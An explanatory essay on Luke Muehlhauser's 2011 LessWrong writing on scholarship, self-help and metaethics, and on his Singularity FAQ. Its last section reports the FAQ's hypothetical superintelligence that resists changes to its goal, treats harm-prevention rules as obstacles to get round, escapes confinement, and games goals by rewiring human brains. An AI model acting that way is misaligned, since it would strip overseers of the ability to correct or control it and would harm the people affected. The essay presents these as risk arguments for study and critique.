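# Luke Muehlhauser's LessWrong writing and his path to leading the Singularity Institute

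## Who was Luke Muehlhauser, and how did he want LessWrong to do research?

Luke Muehlhauser is an American writer who spent 2011 summarising academic literature for LessWrong, an online forum on human reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). That November he became executive director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He had no degree and, when he began posting, no research job, but he had a popular blog about atheism. He firmly believed that amateurs should find out what experts already know about a subject before speaking about it.

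LessWrong grew out of a group blog called Overcoming Bias. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Overcoming Bias began in November 2006, and its main writers were the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and moved his old essays there as its first content. He recalls blogging daily from August 2007 to May 2009 and getting around a quarter of a million page views a month. He arranged the essays in "sequences", series of posts meant to be read in order. Other people could post too, and readers voted each post up or down.

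Yudkowsky was also central to the Singularity Institute, which he co-founded in 2000 and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. LessWrong's introduction to *Rationality*, the later book edition of his essays, credits the essays with ideas that shaped both the forum and the Institute. The Institute also recruited and raised money on the forum. The LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong/2010 Articles* lists an invitation from Anna Salamon to become a visiting fellow at the Institute and a call for volunteers. In the last week of December 2010, a post about a $125,000 fundraiser for the Institute drew 378 comments. Not everyone was convinced, and a post from August 2010 was titled "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?", using the Institute's initials.

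Muehlhauser grew up in an evangelical family in Minnesota, the son of a pastor, and lost his faith in January 2007 after he began studying the historical Jesus. He writes in *My Own Story*, a chapter of his online book on AI, that he started the blog Common Sense Atheism to explain atheism to others and that it became one of the most popular of its kind. He enjoyed rewriting professional philosophers' papers in understandable English, and he interviewed many of those philosophers for his podcast, Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot. The Secular Frontier's *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* (2010) recommended the podcast for its impressive guest list and for discussions deeper than most others in the medium, despite poor sound and occasional beginner's mistakes. He made his living setting up computer networks for businesses in Los Angeles.

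Muehlhauser thinks he found LessWrong in mid-2010, and he seems to have read it for some months before posting. His username, lukeprog, does not appear among the authors in the wiki's unfinished list of 2010 articles or in the archive of LessWrong (2010) for 20 to 26 December. His earliest post in the archive of LessWrong (2011) dates from 5 January 2011. He had posted three more by 8 January, including a set of links on formal epistemology and a note on a Bayesian argument for the resurrection of Jesus.

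### Catching up before speaking up

That first post was *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship*. Yudkowsky had already named scholarship as one of twelve virtues of rationality, and Michael Vassar had urged readers in the title of a March 2010 essay to make progress by reading great books. Muehlhauser complained that people praised the virtue more than they practised it. He began with his fellow atheists and two public debates against the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig.

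In the first, the agnostic scholar Bart Ehrman paraphrased David Hume's argument that nobody can demonstrate a past miracle. Craig put up a slide of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and replied that Ehrman had looked only at how improbable a miracle is beforehand. With $M$ for the miracle and $E$ for the testimony, the theorem reads:

$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(\neg M\mid E)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid \neg M)}$$

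Ehrman's point concerned the first factor on the right. If the odds against a miracle are a million to one, but the testimony is ten million times more likely with a miracle than without one, the final odds are ten to one in favour. Ehrman never addressed the main question, which is whether ancient testimony could ever be that strong. Muehlhauser thought Ehrman looked as if he had never seen the theorem before, although scholars had been discussing Hume in Bayesian terms for two decades. Muehlhauser wrote that the correct answer to Craig was on pages 298 to 341 of J. H. Sobel's *Logic and Theism*.

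In the second debate, Christopher Hitchens asked who designed the designer, and objected that the question leads to an infinite regress. Craig won the exchange by pointing out that one can ask "why?" of any explanation, so the objection would also rule out every successful explanation in science. Muehlhauser acknowledged that there is a better version of "Who made God?" than the one Hitchens gave.

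In both stories, people lose public arguments even though the reply they needed had already been published. LessWrong's writers mostly worked on problems they thought were unsolved, so convincing them to read existing work required a further argument. Muehlhauser pointed to formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that uses mathematics to study induction, belief and choice, and examines the foundations of probability and decision theory. These were among the forum's favourite topics, but in his experience most of its readers had never heard of the field. He had no survey to back this up, though the comments give it some support. One reader with a background in philosophy listed forum discussions that had repeated or recombined ideas from Hume, Quine, Popper and Carnap.

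The same reader then argued with another commenter about decision theory, a subject on which LessWrong had its own theories. The commenter thought the two standard academic theories were both wrong, and asked why anyone should read philosophers if they had nothing better. The reader replied that philosophers had made many attempts at Newcomb's problem, the puzzle behind much of this work, and that the arguments that defeated those attempts might also defeat the forum's theories. This seems a stronger reason for scholarship than either debate with Craig, because a record of failed attempts is especially useful to people who think they have moved beyond existing work.

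Muehlhauser advised readers to prepare for a serious question outside their expertise by reading the Wikipedia article and glancing over its references. They should then read the entry in a specialist encyclopedia, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and after that read or skim an introductory university textbook. He said that he had worked this way, and that he had written almost nothing original in more than 1,000 posts on his own blog.

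### The trouble with soft fields

He also criticised Yudkowsky by name. Yudkowsky had recently argued, from observing his own mind, that working hurts less than procrastinating and that what people fear is the twinge of starting. Muehlhauser called this method inefficient and linked to a chapter on procrastination in an online book, *Psychological Self-Help*, as the kind of summary to begin from.

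One commenter read the chapter and was unimpressed, because it mostly cited casual surveys, subjective descriptions and fuzzy labels. The commenter wrote that when a biologist reports a frog with neon blue spots and a 500 Hz chirp, you can go to Costa Rica and check whether you have found one, but when a psychologist divides procrastinators into "relaxed" and "tense-afraid" types, you get a mental picture that you cannot apply reliably. In the commenter's view, whole subfields were like this, and their authors did not know how little they knew, so it was dangerous to assume that casually studying the leading textbook in a soft field would make you smarter.

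Muehlhauser strongly agreed with that last sentence, but he questioned whether Yudkowsky's essay was more precise and useful than the controlled experiments in the linked book. He thought psychology had to be fairly soft because its subject is much more complicated than those of the hard sciences. The commenter had seen no experiments and asked for a page reference. Muehlhauser replied "Oops" and said the linked chapter contained none, though the book described a few elsewhere, under general techniques for changing behaviour. He added that the book's author had died the year before and had hardly updated it in a decade. He also wondered whether he had picked on Yudkowsky to show that he was willing to disagree with him.

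This graceful concession undermined his example, because he had faulted Yudkowsky for skipping the science and then offered a chapter without experiments. Another commenter doubted that the chapter was on the right subject, since its procrastinators disliked their chores, whereas Yudkowsky was puzzled by putting off work he did not dislike. Yudkowsky's essay applied hyperbolic discounting to mental acts. Hyperbolic discounting is the tendency to weigh immediate drawbacks and rewards far more heavily than slightly later ones. The commenter considered it the right framework for ordinary procrastination too, and had not found it in the linked book.

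Other readers defended psychology by arguing that a science of behaviour need not wait for neurobiology, just as gunners do not need relativity to aim a missile. That is true, but the original complaint was about vagueness, not the level of description. A literature review cannot remove vagueness that is already in the studies it covers.

Muehlhauser seems to have accepted some of this. In *Costs and Benefits of Scholarship*, posted on 22 March 2011, he declined to argue that scholarship is "always or even usually" the rational way to make progress on a problem. He had recently found and read or skimmed 90% of the literature on machine ethics, a small and young field, in about 40 hours. Older fields would take far longer. For procrastination he now recommended a better source, a 2007 review by the psychologist Piers Steel that statistically pools the results of many studies, but warned that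 "Psychology is not settled chemistry". He also thought some subjects could make a reader dumber, including postmodernism, theology, literary theory and most analytic philosophy. He added, crediting a reader for the point, that a long list of footnotes can hide that an article's ideas are worth little.

It is still unclear how a newcomer can recognise such a field from outside. Muehlhauser mentioned that heuristics for this exist, and he promised wider wisdom only to readers whose rationality skills were already sharp. But the people who most need a review of an unfamiliar subject are usually the least able to judge it.

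### The method in detail

Muehlhauser published the full procedure on 9 May 2011 in *Scholarship*, a guide to doing research efficiently. He recommended starting with a review article, preferably from the past five years. A good one explains the field's vocabulary, describes its open and solved problems, names the people working on them, and cites the key studies. He considered an edited volume of such reviews even better, because having several authors protects a beginner from absorbing one researcher's perspective. Large fields have handbooks of these reviews. He warned against starting with edited volumes that collect new research instead. For basic questions, a recent introductory textbook may work just as well, since he regarded textbooks as book-length reviews for undergraduates.

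None of this works if you don't know what researchers call their field, and Muehlhauser was most useful on this problem. He wanted to understand pleasure and desire in the brain, and eventually discovered affective neuroscience, the study of emotion. It taught him a lot about pleasure but little about desire. He wanted to know how desire drives action under uncertainty, which is studied in neuroeconomics. It also took him months to learn that professionals call scientific self-help the "psychology of adjustment". Once he had the term, he quickly found two textbooks.

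After the overview he went "granular", looking up the relevant researchers' home pages, reading abstracts on Google Scholar, and listing the papers that deserved a closer look. He could download many of them directly, and he used the computers in a university library for the rest. If that failed, he wrote to the author or asked friends at other universities. He never bought single articles, which usually cost $15 to $40, though he was spending over $150 a month on textbooks and edited volumes. He then skimmed the promising papers for the information he wanted, watching for obvious flaws in design or argument. Emails to researchers worked best with one or two very specific questions that quoted their recent work. He found that philosophers were more excited to get them than neuroscientists were. Finally, he asked readers to write up their results for everyone else.

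When he could not get a study, he decided how much weight to give it from the abstract, published responses and the researcher's history. This is probably the weakest step, because design flaws are hard to see from an abstract. He acknowledged a bigger limit, that a good edited volume doesn't protect the reader from a field that is mostly misguided, as he thought machine ethics and mainstream philosophy were.

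In the guide, Muehlhauser introduced himself as someone who "now consumes whole fields of knowledge in mere weeks". A commenter with more than ten years of self-teaching objected strongly. The commenter had needed nearly two years of rigorous study in mathematics to talk to people with doctorates at a level slightly below theirs, and over six months for antenna design alone. As a test, the commenter suggested downloading a university's postgraduate exams and seeing whether you can answer half the questions. "Oh goodness, no", Muehlhauser answered. He had meant only that he learned enough to extract what he wanted and write a fairly well-researched post, and he thought mastery was rarely worth his time. That is a reasonable aim, but someone at that level may not be able to tell when the experts are wrong.

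He also asked readers to do research together. On 16 January, Muehlhauser (2011) began a list of recommended textbooks in *The best textbooks on every subject*. It had three rules, which a later thread, *Update the best textbooks on every subject list*, repeats. Contributors must name their favourite textbook on a subject; they must have read at least two others on it; and they must name those others and explain why their choice is better. The second and third rules guard against praise for a book that impresses only because the reader knows no other. Muehlhauser had in mind a popular LessWrong author who had recommended Bertrand Russell's history of Western philosophy to him, then admitted to having read little else in the area. Muehlhauser's own choice was Norman Melchert's *The Great Conversation*, which he compared with Russell's book and two longer histories.

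### Reception

These posts were popular with readers. The scholarship post has 336 points in LessWrong's archive for 4 to 10 January 2011, and the next highest post from that week has 113. The May guide has 248. The textbook list had close to 600 points and nearly 400 comments about eleven years after Muehlhauser posted it, though a post that asks for contributions naturally attracts comments. These totals include votes from later years, so they measure lasting regard better than first reactions. Some readers eventually spoke of "lukeprog fatigue". One used the phrase in a comment on Muehlhauser's existential risk post, which the reader thought would have scored far higher if anyone else had written it. Another attributed the fatigue to Muehlhauser's repeated posts about how rationality had affected him.

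Around 2020, in response to a new guide to literature reviews, a member of the LessWrong team remembered Muehlhauser as the site's symbol of scholarship and regretted that he could no longer contribute as much. The guide's author believed that most people writing on the site probably did not know how to do a literature review, which was close to Muehlhauser's own complaint nine years earlier. The team member said that making LessWrong more scholarly was still a major focus of the job, but did not want literature reviews to become too high a barrier to posting, because there is value in thinking a question through afresh.

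The way the textbook list has aged recalls the argument about soft fields. The reader who asked for an update particularly wanted books that account for the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings, especially in psychology, do not hold up when other researchers repeat the work. A site administrator pinned the old thread to the front page so people would add to it. Muehlhauser's rules only require comparing textbooks with one another, so the best of three books could still teach results that later failed to replicate.

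## What did his reviews of self-help and metaethics argue, and have they held up?

In 2011, Muehlhauser tried his research method on self-help and metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and whether moral claims can be true. Few readers of self-help books ever saw the scientific literature on the subject, so he summarised it. In metaethics, he thought the professionals had been repeating the same arguments without making progress, and he expected to do better.

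### Self-help

Muehlhauser's self-help sequence, *The Science of Winning at Life*, has seven posts, each ending with a long list of academic references. The last one, on romantic relationships and attraction, set off a dispute on the forum. In the opening overview, from January 2011, he called much of the self-help industry a sham and complained that most authors write to sell books rather than to help. Two large guides rate popular self-help books by professional psychologists' opinions, but he warned that those opinions very often depart from the data. Even his favourite book on the subject, the university textbook *Psychology Applied to Modern Life*, could often offer only scientific opinion, because researchers had run so few experiments.

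He found more experiments on studying, and he told readers to organise material in an outline, avoid cramming, and test themselves repeatedly with at least 24 hours between sessions. "Basically: use Anki", he concluded, referring to a free flashcard program that shows a card again sooner if the learner found it hard. He had little to offer on productivity except professionals' usual advice, and he admitted that experiments were lacking.

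He ranked factors in happiness by how closely they correlate with people's own ratings of their happiness and life satisfaction. Genes, a good relationship and satisfying work correlated most strongly. Health, social activity and religiosity correlated moderately. Age, gender, parenthood, intelligence and looks did not correlate much, and neither did money for anyone above the poverty line. He wrote that researchers had also demonstrated causal links for many of these factors, but he left those out as too complicated for a short article. That is a serious omission in a self-help post, since happy people may find it easier to stay married.

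In *How to Beat Procrastination*, Muehlhauser went back to the subject on which he had criticised Yudkowsky, this time with controlled studies and surveys to cite. He built the post on a formula from the psychologist Piers Steel:

$$\text{Motivation}=\frac{\text{Expectancy}\times\text{Value}}{\text{Impulsiveness}\times\text{Delay}}$$

Expectancy is how likely you think you are to succeed, and value is how rewarding the task is, including how pleasant it is to do. Delay is how long you must wait for the reward, and impulsiveness is how much waiting reduces your motivation.

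Muehlhauser's example was a student with a term paper, and invented numbers show how the formula works. Suppose she gives herself a 50% chance of a good grade, values the grade at 80, has an impulsiveness of 2, and will get the grade in 40 days. Her motivation to write is 0.5 × 80 ÷ (2 × 40) = 0.5. A party tomorrow is worth only 10 to her, but she is 90% sure of enjoying it, so her motivation to go is 0.9 × 10 ÷ (2 × 1) = 4.5, and she goes. If the same invitation comes when the grade is four days away, her motivation to write is 0.5 × 80 ÷ (2 × 4) = 5, and she stays in to write.

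Impulsiveness cancels out of this comparison. Halving it doubles both scores, so the party still wins at 40 days, which is awkward because Muehlhauser called impulsiveness the biggest factor in procrastination on average. One of his notes gives Steel's full formula, which solves this with a constant in the denominator that keeps motivation from approaching infinity as the delay approaches zero. If the constant is 1, the student with an impulsiveness of 2 still prefers the party, by 3 to about 0.5. A much more patient student, with an impulsiveness of 0.05, scores the paper at 40 ÷ (1 + 0.05 × 40) ≈ 13.3 and the party at 9 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 8.6, and starts writing 40 days early.

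Muehlhauser wrote that the equation accounts for every major finding on procrastination, but the works he cited for this were Steel's own. Much of the underlying evidence was correlational, such as the 39 studies linking procrastination to low confidence in one's abilities. Such correlations support the choice of variables but don't show that people multiply and divide them. The definition of the variables also varies somewhat. In Scientific American's *Why Do Today What You Can Put Off Until Tomorrow*, the I in Steel's formula stands for the immediacy of the task, not the impulsiveness of the person.

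The post gives practical advice, such as unplugging your router, or pledging money that will go to an organisation you hate if you fail. Most of the advice comes from Steel's book and has references. But Muehlhauser also listed, without references, things that "have worked for many people", including giving up wheat and other grains and taking the drug modafinil. One reader objected to diagnosing which term is low and treating that one, arguing that you should work on whichever term you can change most easily, and that a term may well be low because you have little control over it.

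### How the advice has aged

The study advice has held up well. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, pooled 31 results from classroom studies with more than 3,000 students. They required at least a day between sessions, the same minimum Muehlhauser recommended. Students who spaced their study beat those who massed it by 0.54 standard deviations, which puts the average student who spaced ahead of about 70% of the massed group. According to *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions*, a 2025 review, self-testing has an effect of about 0.50 in classrooms. In a small experiment described in *Retrieval practice enhances learning in real primary school settings*, children who tested themselves scored 68%, against 41% for those who reread, but spacing made no difference.

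The advice to "use Anki" has weaker support than the principles behind it. *A Systematic Review of Spaced Repetition, Retrieval Practice, and Academic Performance* (Luu and Severance, 2026) examined 21 studies of medical students. Most of the controlled studies found that spaced self-testing improved exam results or retention. Studies of students who chose to use flashcards on their own had mixed results, and some that measured actual usage, instead of asking students about it, found no link with grades. Students who choose Anki may also differ from their classmates in other ways, so even the positive results are weak evidence that the program itself helps.

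Money is a harder case. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed 1.7 million reports of how 33,391 employed Americans felt at that moment, made on their phones, in *Income and emotional well-being*. Kahneman had earlier found that happiness stops rising between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, while Killingsworth had found no such limit. Together they found a plateau above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. For everyone else happiness kept rising with income, and each doubling of income went with a similar gain.

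The gains are small, though. The correlation was 0.09, and people with incomes of $250,000 were about five points happier on a 100-point scale than those on $15,000, which is a little over one point per doubling of income. Muehlhauser was right that the correlation is weak, at least for everyday mood, but wrong if he meant that money stops mattering above the poverty line.

His definition of well-being also included life satisfaction, and there the differences look larger. A follow-up study by Killingsworth, covered in BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), compared ordinary earners with millionaires and billionaires. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, people on low incomes rated their lives just above 4 out of 7, and the very rich rated theirs close to 6. The study does not show that money caused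 the difference, and few readers of a self-help post could become that rich.

### The argument against conceptual analysis

Muehlhauser wanted to do more than summarise the literature on metaethics. In *What is Metaethics?*, posted on 25 April 2011, he distinguished it from applied and normative ethics. Applied ethics covers questions such as whether euthanasia is acceptable, and normative ethics covers the principles for answering them. Metaethics is about whether there are moral facts, what they would be like, and how anyone could know them.

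He had set himself a deadline a few months earlier, in a discussion with Yudkowsky, who doubted that Muehlhauser was aggressive enough to have the correct answer on paper after twenty years. "I want to solve these problems in 15 years, not 20", Muehlhauser replied, because he wanted answers before advanced AI arrived. Another commenter thought a sufficiently clear thinker could do it in a month. But Muehlhauser also wrote that he did not expect to have solutions in 15 years, mainly because he doubted anyone would pay his living expenses while he worked on them. By the time of *Heading Toward*, the post that announced his metaethics sequence, he remembered this ambition as a prediction that "we could solve metaethics in 15 years", and he now thought much of the subject was solvable straight away.

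His confidence came from his view that philosophers were going about moral philosophy the wrong way. He thought much of it was conceptual analysis, in which philosophers propose conditions for applying a word, then look for imaginary cases where the conditions give the wrong answer. In his posts, two characters named Albert and Barry argue in this way about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in a forest with nobody there. Albert points out that a microphone would record it. Barry imagines aliens who cannot sense vibrations but still hear sounds in their heads. They agree about everything that happens in the forest and disagree only about which definition of "sound" fits their intuitions.

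An exchange in the comments illustrates this. One reader offered a definition of knowledge based on the work of the philosopher Robert Nozick and said it "completely nails it". Under this definition, you know something if it is true, you believe it, you would not believe it if it were false, and you would believe it if it were true. Another commenter imagined a person who believes everything in a certain book and nothing else. The book's author is a habitual liar who is compelled to tell the truth only about the colour of his mother's socks on the day he was born. The believer's opinion about the socks meets all four conditions, but it hardly seems like knowledge. The first reader gave up and decided that "knowledge" was a fuzzy word after all.

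Muehlhauser expected moral words to be worse, since people also use them to persuade. The philosopher Frank Jackson had proposed finding the meaning of "right" from the platitudes ordinary people accept about it, such as that killing is normally wrong. Muehlhauser answered that ordinary people are confused about which platitudes matter, so the debate would never end. He allowed that conceptual analysis has its uses, such as when a judge has to decide whether a law banning vehicles from playgrounds applies to roller skates.

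### Pluralistic moral reductionism

His alternative, in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, was to ask speakers to put the disputed word aside and say what they meant by it, rather than look for the correct definition. LessWrong's members call this "tabooing" a word. The falling tree makes a sound if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in a brain. A definition can still fail if it refers to something that doesn't exist, such as messages carried by fairies.

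He treated moral words in the same way, in three invented conversations with real thinkers:

- The neuroscientist Sam Harris wants to know whether religious totalitarianism or the northern European welfare state is better. By "better" he means whatever tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures, so the evidence favours the welfare state.
- The philosopher Peter Railton wonders whether capitalism is the best economic system. He means the one that a fully informed and perfectly rational agent would approve of if it counted everyone's interests equally. Muehlhauser's answer is that, on the evidence he knows, such an agent would not approve of capitalism.
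- William Lane Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities. By "ought" he means that a just and loving God would approve. Muehlhauser replies that gods do not exist, so the definition has nothing to refer to.

In the Railton conversation, Muehlhauser settles a huge question about capitalism in one sentence and cites nothing. Railton's definition can't settle such questions by itself, since two people could accept it word for word and still disagree about economics. Muehlhauser would probably count that as progress, because they would at least be arguing about facts.

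He took apart the question of whether morality is objective in the same way, by separating three things people mean when they say that moral facts do not depend on us:

| Moral facts are independent of... | Harris's theory | Craig's theory |
|---|---|---|
| all minds | No | No |
| the opinions of any sentient being | Yes | No |
| human opinions | Yes | Yes |

Harris's theory depends on minds, because well-being is a state of mind, but brainwashing everyone into approving of torture would not make torture good for its victims. Craig insists that only a morality based on God can be objective. Muehlhauser replied that this is false in all three senses of "objective", and that even a morality based on the preferences of Washoe, a chimpanzee, would be independent of human opinions. The comparison is a little hasty, because Craig's definition refers to an *essentially* just God, and he could say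 that morality rests on God's nature rather than God's opinions.

Muehlhauser had two replies to G. E. Moore's open question argument. "He's an unmarried man, but is he a bachelor?" is a silly question, whereas "This is pleasant, but is it good?" seems to stay open whatever you put in place of "pleasant". From this, Moore concluded that goodness is not identical to any natural property. Muehlhauser answered that the question is out of place if the speaker has just stipulated what "good" means. For the ordinary meaning, he used Yudkowsky's explanation that human values are far too complicated for a short formula and people cannot see their structure, so every simple definition is incomplete and feels that way.

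David Hume was surprised that writers moved from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Muehlhauser proposed spelling the step out, so that "If you want to lose weight, you ought to eat fewer calories than you burn" becomes a factual claim that eating less makes you more likely to get what you want. More generally, he argued that "ought" either ultimately refers to the world of mathematics and physics, in which case there is no gap between "is" and "ought", or refers to nothing. Someone who believes in irreducible moral facts will not accept that choice, and Muehlhauser admitted that the discussion would have to turn to reductionism itself.

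### The question people were really asking

Muehlhauser called all this "austere" metaethics, in which the metaethicist asks what you mean by "right" and then tells you what is right. He knew it would not help Alex, a character who wants to do the right thing but does not know what she means by "right". An "empathic" metaethicist would help her work out which processes in her brain produced the question, and then answer it. Muehlhauser considered this the hard part and the part that mattered for Friendly AI, and he promised to begin on it in the next few posts.

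Readers quickly noticed the gap. One commenter pointed out that people often disagree about whether an act is moral, talk it over, and change their minds, without changing their definitions or even having clear ones. That is hard to explain if they only mean different things by the same word. *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, a reply on LessWrong, also objected that the theory doesn't answer the question people are really asking.

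Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor to the forum, made the most careful version of this criticism. He suspected that moral words might refer to a shared idea of normativity, the same one people use when they ask for the *correct* decision theory or the *right* starting probabilities, and he did not want to rule this out before anyone understood what "right" meant there. He also thought Muehlhauser was wrong to start by assuming that everything reduces to mathematics and physics and then search only there for the meaning of "ought". Dai thought Muehlhauser had replaced the dispute over moral realism with a question that had a clear answer but did not particularly interest anyone.

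Muehlhauser replied that he had made a conditional claim, not an assumption, and that he doubted humans share a single concept of morality. But when Dai told him that he had not dissolved the question people were really asking, he agreed: "No, I haven't, and I've tried to be clear about that." He said he had dissolved only "some debates that I see some people engaged in". This honest answer narrows the theory's scope a good deal. Pluralistic moral reductionism is useful for ending arguments in which people talk past each other, but it does not settle the old metaethical problem of whether there is anything left to argue about afterwards.

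Another commenter doubted that asking people for definitions would help at all. Biologists identified Gregor Mendel's hereditary "factors" with stretches of DNA because the match explained his laws, and they didn't need to know what Mendel had in mind. Asking also tempts people to overstate their insight into their own concepts. Muehlhauser had conceded much of this in the post, where he suspected that a stipulated definition of "ought" never matches what the speaker really means.

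### The 2017 conclusion and the deadline

Muehlhauser had planned to write up the Singularity Institute's unpublished progress on Yudkowsky's metaethics next, and then to list the open problems for others to work on, but he did neither. Six years later, writing as lukeprog (2017) in *No-Nonsense Metaethics*, he called the sequence "unfinished". He added a concluding post, *Quick thoughts on empathic metaethics*, adapted from a report he wrote for his employer, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation.

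In it, he treats a moral judgment, such as the judgment that an animal matters morally, as a prediction of what he would value if he knew more facts and had much more time to consider arguments. To make this concrete, he imagines thousands of computer copies of his brain that study, argue and gather experiences for ages, and then give him advice he is free to reject. His present intuitions are noisy evidence about the result, so a theory that fit all of them would fit their errors too. For example, he has a built-in disgust at spiders that he does not endorse on reflection.

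He also proposed practising on forecasts he could check, such as what he would think about a particular case in two months. This is sensible, but success over two months is weak evidence that he could forecast the copies' verdict, which nobody can check. The approach is also less new than he had promised in the sequence. Muehlhauser noted that philosophers call it ideal advisor theory or, arguably, reflective equilibrium, and in 2011 he had cited "grave concerns" about reflective equilibrium as a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's theory. And because he forecasts only his own values, Dai cannot use the method to learn whether different people's moral questions are about the same thing. His post on conceptual analysis had drawn 481 comments, but LessWrong's page for the sequence shows none for the conclusion.

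The fifteen years ended in early 2026, and philosophers still don't agree on an answer. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. One LessWrong member has since argued that solving such problems to a deadline and building the answers into an AI is a bad plan, especially while most professional philosophers think the answers are wrong.

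## What did he write about the risks of advanced AI?

Muehlhauser wanted answers in metaethics before advanced AI arrived. He explained why in an introduction he wrote for the Singularity Institute's website in 2011 and announced on LessWrong as the *Singularity FAQ*. The Institute, since renamed MIRI, still hosts a 2013 revision, the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, with a notice that it may no longer represent his views or MIRI's.

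### From feedback loop to danger

He began with an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. The machines it designed could design still better ones, and Good called the resulting runaway growth an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser's version of the argument required only a machine that was better than people at designing AI, since it could then improve itself. He expected this repeated self-improvement to end in superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

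Self-improvement becomes a runaway process only if improvements don't get harder too quickly. Suppose a machine's first redesign of itself adds 10 points of ability. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the gains never total more than 20 points, but if each adds 10% more, the twentieth adds about 61 points and the total grows without limit. A reader of an early draft of the FAQ had once doubted the intelligence explosion for this reason. The reader thought a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky had mostly answered the doubt, but wanted the FAQ to address it. In the 2013 text, Muehlhauser mentions only that some people expect hidden obstacles.

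Muehlhauser followed the AI researcher Shane Legg in defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, more intelligence almost automatically brings more power. He anticipated the objection that a gun or a lot of money is more powerful than intelligence, and answered that intelligence produced both. Human intelligence did produce them, but it took many people a very long time, so this is weak evidence that one machine could become powerful quickly.

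A powerful machine might be harmless if it cared about people, but Muehlhauser thought few possible machines would, because human motives are a tiny sample of the motives a mind could have. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw materials, which people also need. Following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he also expected machines to protect themselves and preserve their goals. A machine that makes paperclips, for example, would make fewer of them if it let somebody change its goal, so it has a reason to resist. A machine could therefore harm people without hating them, and Muehlhauser quoted Yudkowsky's line that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

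Muehlhauser argued that simple goals would not help because a superintelligence would have two properties, which he called "superpower" and "literalness". Superpower means that it can reach its goals by methods nobody expected. Literalness means that it acts on the mechanisms its designers built, regardless of what they hoped those mechanisms would do. If its goal is to maximise human happiness, it might find it easier to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits their complicated wishes. If its goal is to minimise suffering, it might kill everyone. If its goal is to maximise pleasure, Muehlhauser wrote, drawing on his reading in affective neuroscience, it could alter the brain's "liking" system, which adds pleasure to sensations, so that life in a jar produces as much pleasure as possible.

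Muehlhauser also doubted that extra rules would help, because a superintelligence would treat a rule against harmful actions as an obstacle to its goal and look for a way round it. If the rule were part of the goal instead, somebody would have to define "harm", and the machine could satisfy a definition based on pain by making people unable to feel any. Listing forbidden actions would be like writing a cake recipe that tells the cook not to use avocados, a toaster or vegetables. He also doubted that people could keep a superintelligence safely confined for long.

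Muehlhauser had written that if "harm" means thwarting human desires, the machine could rewire the desires. One reader objected that people also desire to keep the desires they have, so rewiring them would break the rule. Another commenter answered that it depends on when the machine consults people's desires. If it satisfies whatever desires they end up with, it gains by steering them towards desires that are easy to satisfy. If it copies their desires on the day it is switched on, nobody can ever change their mind. The reader replied that the copied desires could include the wish to be able to change one's mind. In that case, the commenter said, the machine again gains by influencing what people change their minds to, perhaps just through very persuasive conversation. This exchange is better than the passage that prompted it, because Muehlhauser had only refuted crude definitions.

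He gave no date of his own for the intelligence explosion, but he collected other people's forecasts:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | Human-level machine intelligence | By 2030 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Intelligence explosion | By 2060 |
| David Chalmers, philosopher | Intelligence explosion | More than 50% likely by 2100 |
| Michael Nielsen, quantum computing expert | Intelligence explosion | Between 0.2% and about 70% likely by 2100 |
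| Attendees of a 2009 AI conference, assuming massive new funding | Superintelligence | 50% likely by 2045, 90% by 2100 (medians) |
| Attendees of a 2011 Oxford conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 50% likely by 2050, 90% by 2150 (medians) |
| Attendees of a 2006 AI conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 41% said never |

Muehlhauser warned that people who already found such AI plausible were more likely to attend the 2009 conference. As of 2026, AI models do expert work in many fields, so "never" looks like the worst answer in the table, and Kurzweil's date no longer looks far-fetched.

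### Could a machine learn morality from examples?

Muehlhauser also considered a proposal much closer to what AI companies later did. Human judges would rate thousands of actions, laws and character traits for moral acceptability, and a machine would learn the principles behind the ratings and apply them to new cases. Engineers had already used this kind of learning to detect underwater mines. He objected that people disagree deeply about morality, and that ratings of present-day cases might not lead to the right decisions in a world that a superintelligence had radically reshaped. The machine might also learn a pattern that fits the ratings only by coincidence.

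To illustrate such coincidences, he told a story about researchers who took 100 photos of camouflaged tanks in a forest and 100 of trees. They trained a machine on 50 of each, and it sorted the remaining photos perfectly but did badly on new ones. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees on sunny days, so the machine had learned to recognise the weather. Testing it on the other half of the photos did not reveal the mistake, because they had the same flaw.

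The events in the story may never have happened. Muehlhauser called it a parable and cited a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky instead of an experiment. Different versions have circulated for decades, and apparently no one has found an original study.

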